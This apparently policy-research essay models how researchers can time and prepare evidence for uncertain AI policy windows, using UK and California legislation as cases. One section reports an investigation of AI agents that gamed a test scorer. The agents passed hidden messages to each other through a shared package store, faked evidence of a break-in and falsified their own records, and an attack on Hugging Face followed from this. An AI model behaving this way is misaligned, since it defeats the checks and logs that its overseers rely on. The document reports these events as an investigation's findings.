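Ministers usually introduce the bills they name in a King's Speech. The 2024 speech promised more than 35, and Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists three that ministers had not introduced when the session ended in April 2026, on energy independence, conversion practices, and race and disability equality. If those were the only ones missing, ministers introduced a little over 90%. The true share may be lower, because Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was listing pledges to watch and did not claim to include every missing bill.

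That rate did not apply to frontier AI, because the speech did not name an AI bill. An observer who noticed this in July 2024 should have made an initial estimate well below 90%, though perhaps still above half because of Labour's manifesto pledge and large majority.

After that, the missed dates were the best evidence. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts from even odds and, after *n* failures in *n* attempts, gives the next attempt a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. The government had produced no draft by the end of 2024, no bill after the summer of 2025 and, on Lord Holmes's account, no autumn consultation. By early 2026, those three failures gave the next date a one in five chance. The rule is crude, because the delays shared causes and Kyle's promise of a bill in the next session deserved some weight, but a researcher would have done better using it than assuming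 that the government would meet each new date.

The same reasoning is little help in predicting whether Britain will ever pass such a law. With a one in five chance of a bill in the next King's Speech, there could still be a good chance of one within ten years, particularly after a serious incident.

Private members' bills are a poor substitute for a government bill. Since 2010, a session of normal length has usually produced about five to 25 Acts from well over 100 such bills. An AI bill that ministers opposed was much less likely to pass than those figures suggest.

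### The cyber security clause

The cyber security bill's timetable, by contrast, was far easier to predict than its contents. Once the bill reached the Lords in June 2026, report stage was clearly going to offer a late opportunity for amendments. But when peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister pointed them to other work. Even after the Hugging Face attack, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a government clause on AI agents at well under half.

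That estimate should have risen by early September, because peers had tabled several AI amendments and ministers were reportedly exploring powers of their own. The Cabinet Office's announcement on 12 October made a clause likely. But a researcher could not tell from it that ministers would choose a power to gather information after an incident, and so could have known the bill and roughly the date but not which evidence would be relevant.

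### Whether hindsight makes this look easier

Once people know how something ended, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events. Those told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to ignore it. Anyone who now looks for early signs of these policy windows will find some, because they know which signs to look for.

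One way to test the objection is to count only forecasts published before the event. The revocation easily meets that standard, because Trump said more than a year in advance which day he would do it, and the White House presented the result as a promise kept.

The defeat of the moratorium fails the same test. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes the Senate's decision as "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose a ten-year ban. That is a fair description of the vote, but the result was not clear beforehand. A day earlier, Sentinel's forecasters had given the opposite outcome a 63% chance. Their estimate may still have been sound, since events with a 63% probability should fail to happen 37% of the time. It would take many similar forecasts to show whether the group was overconfident.

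The main forecasts on record for the British bill were the ministers' own, and they were wrong. Observers could have doubted the later dates at the time, because each missed date was public before ministers or their colleagues offered the next one.

The objection is strongest for the cyber clause. PauseAI UK's evidence of January 2026 made a proposal rather than a prediction, and it looks prescient because ministers later legislated on a similar subject in the same bill. They adopted none of the stronger measures that others proposed for the bill. In January, an observer could not have told from the bill's timetable which proposals to take seriously.

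## Deciding what to prepare when the date is unknown

Researchers who cannot forecast the date of a decision can still compare ways of preparing for it if they can guess roughly how often such decisions come up. They can do this with a simple model. The numbers used here are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates for a real bill.

The method comes from health economics and finance. Health economists use value-of-information analysis to decide whether another clinical trial is worth paying for, based on how much it would improve the decision about a treatment. Real options analysis applies the logic of financial options to other investments. A firm pays a small amount now for the right to invest more later.

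### What a finding is worth on the day

Evidence is valuable to a decision only if it might change that decision. Suppose officials drafting a bill plan to set a threshold at one level, and a study has a 30% chance of showing that a different level would be better. If switching to that level would be worth 50 units to the public, and officials would act on the result two times out of three, the study is worth 0.3 × 50 × 2/3 = 10 units on the day they decide. Call this value V. The units can be anything, as long as costs are in the same units.

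An excellent study can have a V close to zero if officials have already made up their minds, as the White House had about Utah's HB 286.

*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) uses this approach to decide when a health service should wait. If the service cannot undo the adoption of a new treatment, it should run a trial first when the information is worth more than the cost of the trial plus the loss to patients who go without the treatment in the meantime. The health service chooses its own date, but a researcher hoping to inform a bill cannot, so the model must also describe the timing.

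### Windows that open at random

The model has three more quantities:

- λ is the average number of windows that open per year. They open at random, whatever happened before.
- δ is the rate at which a finding loses value, so that after *t* years it is worth V·e^(−δt). The evidence half-life, the time in which it loses half its value, is 0.693/δ.
- H is the number of years the researcher plans for, such as the length of a grant.

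For a study finished today, the chance that the first window opens at around time *t* is proportional to λe^(−λt), and by then the finding is worth V·e^(−δt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times from zero to H gives the expected return:

V · λ/(λ+δ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+δ)H))

The fraction λ/(λ+δ) compares how often windows open with how fast the evidence ages. It is close to one when windows open often and the evidence ages slowly. The last factor allows for the chance that no window opens before the researcher's time runs out.

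If λ = 0.5 (one window every two years on average), the evidence has a half-life of one year, H = 3 and V = 10, then the fraction is 0.419 and the last factor is 0.972. The study therefore returns about 4.1, or about 2.1 after subtracting a cost of 2.

The average wait of two years is a poor basis for planning, because there is a 39% chance that the first window opens within one year and a 22% chance that none opens within three. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Broad Timelines* about forecasts of when AI will transform the world. One forecaster's estimates imply a 28% chance that this happens in the current US presidential term and a 35% chance in the next. Ord argues that it would be a mistake to prepare only for the next term just because it is slightly more likely. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then it may be too late for a considered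 response.

### Three strategies

A researcher could finish the study now, wait and start when a window opens, or prepare everything except the final run. This last option would involve writing the protocol and code, arranging access to data and models, and testing that everything works.

| Strategy | Cost now | Cost when a window opens | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the study now | 2 | None | 2.1 |
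| Wait, then start | None | 2 | 0, if the study takes longer than the window lasts |
| Prepare now, then rerun | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

Preparation has the highest net value because the researcher brings a fresh result to the decision. The chance of a window opening within three years is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%, so the net value is 0.777 × (10 − 0.5) − 1.5 = 5.9. The researcher spends 1.5 on preparation at the start and 0.5 on the rerun only if a window opens, so the initial 1.5 is similar to the price of an option.

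Waiting nets nothing because a researcher who sees there is too little time never begins. But if the whole study fitted inside the window, waiting would net 0.777 × (10 − 2) = 6.2, slightly more than preparation, because the researcher would use no resources in the 22% of cases where no window opened. Preparation is therefore worthwhile only when the study would not otherwise fit inside the window. MultiState could count state AI laws within days of seeing the moratorium, but nobody could arrange access to an unreleased model and design tests for it that quickly.

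Some tasks also have to be done in sequence. For example, a team may need a data agreement before it can write the code. An essay for the Global Priorities Project calls this "serial depth" and gives it as a reason to start early, because adding people later cannot fully make up for lost time. The essay's main reason for delaying specific research is "nearsightedness", the difficulty of knowing far in advance which work will be useful. A team can account for both by preparing everything except the final run.

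The OECD calls the value of information gained by delaying a decision under uncertainty "quasi-option value." A researcher who delays the final run learns which models are current and what the bill contains. Preparing in advance lets the researcher wait for this information and still have a chance to finish on time.

*Wait-and-See* (Stokey 2013) models a closely parallel case, in which a firm expects a tax reform but does not know the new rate. The firm stores up projects, stops investing shortly before the reform, and then invests on a scale that suits the new rate. In one numerical example, the rate rises by either 2 or 22 percentage points, with roughly equal probability. The option to store projects gives the firm about 42% of the benefit of knowing the rate in advance.

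When the date of the reform is also random, Stokey's firm stores projects only if the reform is likely enough to come soon. The same is true of research. On the numbers above, preparation breaks even if a window opens about once every 17 years, and a finished study breaks even if one opens about every five years. But Stokey's firm can still invest profitably after the reform, while a researcher who misses a vote has usually missed the chance to affect it, so waiting without preparing is riskier for the researcher.

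Even for a firm, more uncertainty does not always favour waiting. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares tax policy that drifts with tax policy that jumps. When policy jumps, the expectation of a change reduces the gain from delay, and firms may invest sooner as uncertainty grows. Policy windows look more like jumps than drift.

### When the rerun takes longer than the window

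The moratorium on state AI laws was public for 51 days before the Senate removed it, but British peers had the text of the AI clause in the cyber security bill for only seven days before debating it. A rerun that takes 21 days would fit into the first window but not the second.

If every window lasts seven days, preparation nets −1.5, because the researcher does the work but can never use it. The finished study still nets 2.1 and waiting still nets zero, so preparation goes from the best of the three strategies to the worst.

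Windows vary in length, so the choice depends on the share of them, *q*, that are long enough. If researchers can tell on the first day whether they have time, preparation has a net value of 7.4*q* − 1.5, which is higher than the finished study's when *q* is above about 48%. A window can also be shorter in practice than it looks because the text keeps changing, as the moratorium's did. A long rerun then helps only if it answers a question that still matters after the changes.

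A researcher can avoid much of this risk by completing the study now and keeping everything needed to rerun it. This costs 2 at the start and another 0.5 if there is time for a rerun. If there is no time, the older result is still available.

| Share of windows long enough | Finish once | Prepare only | Finish, then rerun if possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Half | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
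| None | 2.1 | −1.5 | 2.1 |

In the model, finishing a first version beats preparation alone unless more than about 88% of windows are long enough. This is probably the model's most useful result, because few researchers could be that confident about the length of a window that has not opened.

When policy windows are too short to rerun a study in, researchers can repeat it on a schedule beforehand. Repeating it once a year until a window opens raises the net value from 2.1 to 3.3. A six-month schedule raises it only slightly more, to 3.4, and a four-month schedule yields 2.9, because the extra runs subtract more value than the fresher results add.

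The rerun's speed matters much more than its cost. If windows last 51 days, tripling the cost from 0.5 to 1.5 only reduces the value of preparation from 5.9 to 5.1, but tripling the rerun's length from 21 days to 63 would make it miss the window.

### How fast evidence ages

The half-life of one year is the weakest assumption in the model, because nobody has measured how quickly AI evidence loses value to decision-makers. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, did measure how old the tested AI models were in 40 empirical studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study had been out for a median of 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review.

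If a finding's value halves every year after the model's release, the expected return on a study that appears 395 days after release falls from 4.1 to 1.9, slightly less than the study cost. A study that appears after 56 days has an expected return of 3.7. This is only an illustration, because Iacono selected the 40 studies for variety rather than at random, coded them alone, and uses "half-lives" as a metaphor without estimating a rate of decay.

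A much larger audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), found that many evaluations test models that are already behind the best available. It compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 papers with the best ones publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers did not say when they had run their tests, so the audit often had to estimate the date. Among 746 papers that did say, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the true size of the lag is uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a finding about an older model may still hold for a newer one.

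Different findings age at different speeds. Iacono expects claims about what current AI can do to date quickly, and findings about people and institutions often to last longer. With every other number unchanged, the half-life has a large effect on the value of a study finished now:

| Evidence half-life | Finish once | Prepare now, then rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| One year | 2.1 | 5.9 |
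| Five years | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| The finding never ages | 5.8 | 5.9 |

These figures assume that every window is long enough for a rerun. Even so, a researcher studying how state officials enforce consumer law loses little by finishing early, but a test of whether the newest models can carry out a cyber attack is worth much more if the team can repeat it.

Iacono suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance, such as difficult ones or those near an important threshold, and rerunning only these on the new model. That could make it realistic to finish a rerun in 21 days, or even seven. But nobody has yet established whether results on such a small set reliably predict the full result, and only three of the 40 studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model.

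Evidence may also lose its value suddenly rather than gradually. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes evidence that decays until it is no longer good enough to justify a decision. If officials ignored any finding that had lost more than half its value, the finished study in the example would be useful for only a year, and its net value would fall from 2.1 to 0.9.

The questions that matter to a decision can change over time, as can their answers. *The Half-Life of Truth* (Philips, Claxton and Palmer, 2008) criticises health economists for choosing a seemingly arbitrary number of years over which research will be useful, and instead models changes in technology, prices and evidence directly. It finds that the value of resolving uncertainty about a decision can rise or fall over time, but the value of what current research can measure tends to decline. AI policy could easily follow the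 same pattern. Research on AI agents may become more valuable to Parliament every year, while any particular test of today's agents becomes less valuable.

### A bill that keeps slipping

So far the model assumes that a window will open eventually. After a promise like the one in the 2024 King's Speech, a researcher also has to ask whether the government will introduce the bill at all.

Suppose that in July 2024 there was an 80% chance that the bill was real, meaning that ministers would introduce it sooner or later, and a 20% chance that they never would. If it was real, it would arrive at random at a rate of one a year. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that it is still real after *t* years of silence:

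0.8e^(−t) / (0.8e^(−t) + 0.2)

By the King's Speech of May 2026, 1.82 years had passed since the original promise without a bill. If a bill were eventually coming, there would be only about a 16% chance of waiting longer than that, whereas its absence would be certain if it were never coming. The chance that the bill will ever come therefore falls from 80% to about 39%. The chance that it arrives within the next year falls from about 51% to 25%, close to the one in five that Laplace's rule gave for the next promised date.

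The 39% depends heavily on how quickly a real bill would arrive. If the average wait were two years, silence would be weaker evidence against the bill, and the chance that it was real would still be about 62%. But the longer wait would also make the chance of it arriving within the next year 24%, almost the same as before. Two researchers could therefore disagree strongly about whether ministers meant their promise and still make the same plans for the next 12 months.

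The King's Speech in May 2026 added to the evidence from silence by omitting the bill. If ministers would leave out a real bill half the time and an abandoned one every time, the chance that the bill was real drops again, to about 24%, and the chance of seeing it within a year drops to 15%. A firm new promise would raise both figures, but by less after each earlier promise that came to nothing.

A researcher can use these probabilities to decide when to stop investing. If silence is the only evidence, and V, the costs and the three-year horizon stay the same, commissioning a new study stops being worthwhile after about two years. Building a new protocol stops being worthwhile after about three, assuming the bill would leave enough time for a rerun. Researchers who have already built a protocol should usually keep it, because the 1.5 is already spent and they need to do the rerun only if the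 bill appears. They should still account for upkeep, which the model omits and which may be substantial if access to data or models expires.

### A decision that may not last

When a later government may undo a decision, the simplest adjustment is to multiply V by the chance that the decision survives long enough to matter. In October 2024, Executive Order 14110 had roughly a 50% chance of surviving the next inauguration, which reduces V from 10 to 5. The net value of the finished study then falls to almost zero, and the net value of preparation falls from 5.9 to 2.0.

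This calculation undervalues revoked decisions by treating them as worthless. NIST's finished guides stayed available after President Trump revoked the order, so evidence that had shaped them could still be useful. If 40% of a finding's value would outlast a revocation, then with the same even odds, V is 7 and the net value of preparing is about 3.5. Researchers can therefore improve their prospects by aiming for the parts of a decision most likely to survive, even if those parts are less ambitious.

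The risk of reversal also varies with the date, and for this order most of the risk fell on inauguration day. Evidence that agencies could use in early 2024 had most of a year to take effect, compared with a few weeks for evidence that arrived that December.

One advantage of an easily reversed decision is that officials can revise it when they learn more. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* considers a health service that adopts a treatment while continuing to study it. If reversal is costly, further study is less valuable, because the service has reason to change course less often and gains less when it does. Similarly, a study that arrives a month late may still improve guidance that an agency can rewrite, but it is much less likely to change an Act of Parliament.

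### Where the model fails

Windows are unlikely to open independently, because one incident, such as the Hugging Face attack, can prompt several proposals. If windows average 0.5 a year but arrive in clusters of three, a cluster comes only once every six years on average. The chance of at least one window in three years then falls from 78% to 39%, though a researcher who gets one is likely to get more. A team that can manage only one rerun at a time may have to choose between windows, so some of the value of preparation depends on having spare staff after an incident.

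The rates can also change. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, the old government's years of silence became weaker evidence about what the new one would do, so researchers had reason to set a new starting probability rather than continue the old calculation. Technical progress could change several numbers at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that very rapid progress would give governments less time to adapt and make advance preparation more urgent. In the model, findings would go out of date faster, and a 21-day rerun might be too slow for most windows.

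λ should also include every bill that could carry the same idea. Suppose a preemption clause could appear in a budget bill or the defence bill, each at a rate of 0.2 a year, or in a bill of its own at 0.1. A study that is useful for any of them has a combined rate of 0.5. If it is useful only for the budget bill, the rate is 0.2, and a finished study nets 0.1 instead of 2.1. Adding the rates assumes that the bills are independent, but supporters of preemption turned to the defence bill partly because they had failed to get it into the budget bill. More than one window may also open in the three years. If a researcher can use them all, a finished study nets 4.3 and preparation nets 12.8.

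People with limited time may still have to choose which window to prepare for. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares the value of urgent work with that of work more likely to be needed later by multiplying three ratios: how likely each need is, how relevant today's work will be to it, and how much work other people will have done by then. The last ratio favours the urgent problem, because others will have done less work on it and extra work therefore adds more.

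Cotton-Barratt compared scenarios in which advanced AI arrives within 20 years with those in which it arrives later, but the method also applies to legislation. A bill with a 20% chance of reaching a vote in three months may deserve more attention than one with a 60% chance in two years. If five times as much research will be available for the later bill, and today's work is equally relevant to both, an extra month of work on the earlier bill is worth about 1.7 times as much as a month on the later one.

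That result could easily reverse. In Cotton-Barratt's example, the median guesses of a few colleagues made work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. When he assumed that work done today would attract more work later, work on the later scenario became about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Since such guesses are unreliable, it is safer to look for a plan that does reasonably well across many of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends this approach for AI emergencies. Planners would test which capabilities they need across many possible futures instead of betting on the most likely one. Finishing a first version and keeping it ready to rerun is a good candidate by that standard, because it does best or close to best whatever the share of long windows.

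In the model, researchers also cannot influence how often windows open. In practice, a published finding can sometimes help to open one, while an unpublished protocol cannot. When every window is long enough for a rerun, preparation alone nets 5.9 and finishing first nets 5.4. But if publication raised the rate of windows from 0.5 to 0.6 a year, finishing first would net more.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting for strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to gather, particularly when the proposed rules would require companies to be more transparent. For instance, a law that made developers report incidents would give researchers data for later decisions. For a bill of that kind, V should include the value of what researchers could learn if it passed. A preliminary finding in time for the vote may be more useful than a better one that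 depends on data the law would have produced.

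## How researchers keep work usable through delay and reversal

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on frontier AI on 29 September 2024 and signed a narrower one exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote both. Between the two decisions, academics whom Newsom had asked for advice published a report, and Wiener included parts of it in his second bill. This is the clearest American case of AI policy research shaping a new bill after an earlier one failed.

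### From veto to law in California

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm.

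In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and he wanted any state law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". One example he gave was the guidance the US AI Safety Institute was writing. That guidance was still a draft when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 four months later, so anyone planning to base a new bill on it would have needed another source.

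Newsom had asked three senior academics to write a report on how California should govern AI. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles drawn from research on AI and from the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy.

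Wiener had introduced his second bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he amended it to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The US Senate had just removed the moratorium that would have put such a law at risk. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the state Senate agreed by 29 to 8 the next day.

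The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), follows some of the report's suggestions closely and leaves out others:

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Public information on safety practices, security and testing | The largest developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Public information on where training data comes from and how people use models | Requires only a statement of intended uses |
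| Evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for researchers who test models | Developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved, but need not involve any, and researchers get no protection |
| Whistleblower protection that could extend beyond reports of lawbreaking | Covers serious dangers as well as violations, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and the public may report too |
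| Thresholds that the state can revise as technology changes | A state department recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them |

Outside evaluation was the main recommendation dropped from the bill. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency. The law's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. Wiener had tried to include them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's early analysis, *SB 53*, records amendments that carried out the report's recommendation on outside assessments. By September the bill no longer required independent audits from 2030, according to the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

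The same round of changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The new text appeared on 5 September, a week before the final votes, and the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, Wiener could not later recall key details of the late changes to those protections. Researchers who considered their work finished when the report came out in June would have missed the week when its recommendation on audits was dropped from the bill.

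The report's effect is harder to judge. SB 1047 had already included incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits, so Wiener did not need academics to suggest them. The report probably had more effect on what Newsom was willing to sign. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that the case for signing looked strong because SB 53 drew directly on a report Newsom had commissioned. But Wiener had also dropped the most controversial provision of SB 1047, which might have been enough to get Newsom's signature without the report.

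The idea of audits later returned in a bill that would define who counts as an AI auditor and set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill.

### A threshold that outlived its order

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording as in Biden's order. Legislators have now used that number for several purposes:

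| Measure | What the threshold helps to decide | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Which developers report to the federal government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Which models need safety plans and a way to shut them down | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Which developers publish safety information and report incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
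| HB 286, Utah | Which developers publish safety plans | It died in the state Senate in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Which developers face federal duties on catastrophic risk | It expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

The number was easy to reuse because it did not depend on anything else in the order. A legislature could copy it without creating a new agency or agreeing on how to test for dangerous capabilities. Companies already knew which of their models exceeded it, and a state that chose a different figure would have strengthened the complaint about a patchwork of laws. A revenue threshold has begun to spread in the same way. Broadband Breakfast reports that HB 286 put its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, almost the same threshold as SB 53.

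Reuse is weak evidence that the threshold is a good one. Biden's order had used it only as a stopgap. Bommasani and colleagues accept that computation has practical advantages: developers can estimate it before training, there are established ways to measure it, and data centre operators may be able to check it. But they list several problems:

- Different kinds of model use very different amounts of computation.
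- Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less.
- The amount used in training does not reveal how many people will use a model or for what.
- Developers increasingly improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count.

Efficiency gains alone could make a fixed threshold misleading within a few years. If developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same performance, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2026 model would fall well below the threshold despite being as capable as the earlier one. Meanwhile, the computation behind the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a successor to the 2023 model would use 64 times the threshold by 2026. The law could therefore miss capable small models while covering more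 and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

The report concluded that computation works best as an easy first filter and that laws should not use it alone. SB 53 technically follows this advice, because its main duties also depend on revenue. But the report had warned against general measures of company size, because small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential models. It described thresholds based on tests for dangerous capabilities or on a model's actual effects as more promising, but said that neither was ready. When asked to comment on the draft, some people defended computing thresholds as necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

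The law also closes one gap by counting the computation a developer uses to fine-tune a model after its original training. It also gives researchers a fixed date, which is rare in this field. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, taking account of input from academics and others. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The report recommends the same three practical considerations for choosing a threshold.

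### Work that suits more than one decision

The California report stayed useful whatever Wiener proposed next because it did not tie its findings to SB 1047 or any other bill. Much of its evidence will also age slowly because it concerns past events, such as tobacco companies suppressing research on smoking, that new AI models do not change. But general findings leave more for politicians to decide. Several people who commented on the draft complained that it did not define terms such as "incident" and "harm". SB 53's drafters had to supply the definitions, and three of their four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. General principles also made it easy for politicians to adopt the recommendation on transparency without the one on outside evaluation.

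A team can reduce this problem by publishing a general finding with a few precise clauses or definitions that drafters could use in different bills. This takes legal skill that many technical teams lack, and the clauses need updating when related laws change.

Researchers can also write up one finding for several audiences. Some researchers who worked on the California report had already written advice on incident reporting for the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the federal government. They reused the argument in California, where a version of the idea became law. The argument would have had less effect if they had made it only to federal officials.

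Each version takes time to write, and a legislator who reads a report, a blog post and an opinion article about the same study may mistake them for separate evidence. Researchers can avoid this confusion by naming the original study in every version and keeping the numbers identical.

Regularly updated reviews help when a team must explain the state of the evidence at short notice. The California report relied on the International AI Safety Report, for which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had brought together 96 experts, instead of including its own survey of what AI can do. The International AI Safety Report's second full edition came out in February 2026, with two short updates in between. Even so, the California report needed several paragraphs of new findings on risks, including some on biological weapons, between its draft in March and its final version in June.

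Few small teams could organise 96 experts, and a review that has to reflect all their views may often report only that they disagree, so a narrower review is more realistic. The California report also used the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on what they disclose. The index gave 14 developers an average of 15% for disclosing how their models affect the world. A small team can repeat an index like this because the questions stay much the same, but it has to keep finding money for work that rarely seems new.

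Standing relationships with officials are harder to plan. Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 1047 and criticised its veto in a release from Wiener's office (California Senate District 11). It then sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it and often help to draft it, so the group could raise concerns about late amendments in a way that a stranger could not, but it still could not keep the audits in the bill.

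Relationships with policymakers take years to build and can end with a resignation or a reorganisation, as British researchers found when the department responsible for AI disappeared. They can also make it harder for researchers to criticise those policymakers. A team can limit both risks by getting to know permanent officials and members of more than one party, but that takes even more time.

### Six days at OpenAI

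After an incident, officials first ask what happened. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 tested whether outsiders could answer quickly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, four weeks after their first visit and 44 days after the end of the period they studied.

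OpenAI had given its agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software using a known flaw. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents with those tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they could work out the secret codes that would prove success. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they spent days trying to fake evidence of a legitimate break-in. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly as an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

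These findings would help a legislator more than knowing only that an attack happened. The agents also researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale. A law that relies on developers' logs to establish what an agent did may therefore need to require that the agent cannot alter them.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice. After the first visit they had questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, and after the second they pointed out gaps, which OpenAI filled with a broader set of transcripts. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to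 AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, an amount few small teams could afford themselves. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could cover, and excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. It could redact any non-public information, although the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

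A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and blamed OpenAI for them. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal powers to investigate American air crashes. Such access would make investigators less dependent on a company's goodwill. But Congress has not created such a body for AI, and without OpenAI's agreement there would have been no outside investigation in August.

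SB 53 might not fill the gap. The attack did not kill or injure anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' attempts to deceive its monitoring had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even then, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office, which publishes only anonymised totals once a year.

METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of why such behaviour arises. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such investigations could take weeks or months, and that METR suggests narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. A team that adopts this approach should label its early findings as preliminary, because legislators may never read a later correction.

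The investigators also wrote for several audiences. Greenblatt (2026) published a five-minute summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the day after the full report. Another investigator called the attack a "major warning shot" in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence and stressed that the opinions were her own. Keeping the essay separate let her argue for a conclusion without making the report look like advocacy.

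The report came out 54 days before British ministers proposed their clause on AI agents, but there is no public sign that they relied on it when writing the clause.

### Protocols approved before the disaster

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in April 2010, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned a study of clean-up workers but did not start enrolling them until early 2011, months after engineers had capped the well. The researchers therefore had to estimate much of the workers' exposure from job histories and earlier air measurements.

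NIH later created a Disaster Research Response programme, which Miller and colleagues (2016) describe in *Integrating Health Research into Disaster Response*. The programme's staff collected questionnaires and other research tools that scientists could use immediately. They also wrote a general protocol for gathering health data and biological samples, which an ethics board reviewed before any disaster occurred. When a disaster happens, researchers add details such as the location, the hazard and the people affected, and the board can concentrate on what has changed.

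The programme is a real example of preparing everything except the final run, the strategy that did well in the earlier cost comparison when windows were long enough. Between disasters, someone has to update the questionnaires, train researchers and hold exercises. A university's own ethics board may still insist on a full review. The programme also removes only one cause of delay. It can get researchers into the field sooner, but that does not show that officials will use their findings.

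For AI incidents, getting access is more likely than ethics approval to be the slowest step. The equivalent preparation would be to sign an agreement with a developer before anything goes wrong, setting out which logs investigators would see, what the company could redact and who would pay for computing. METR and OpenAI had to settle at least some of these terms during an emergency. A company might refuse to sign in advance, but it would then have to explain why.

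### Advice on using policy windows

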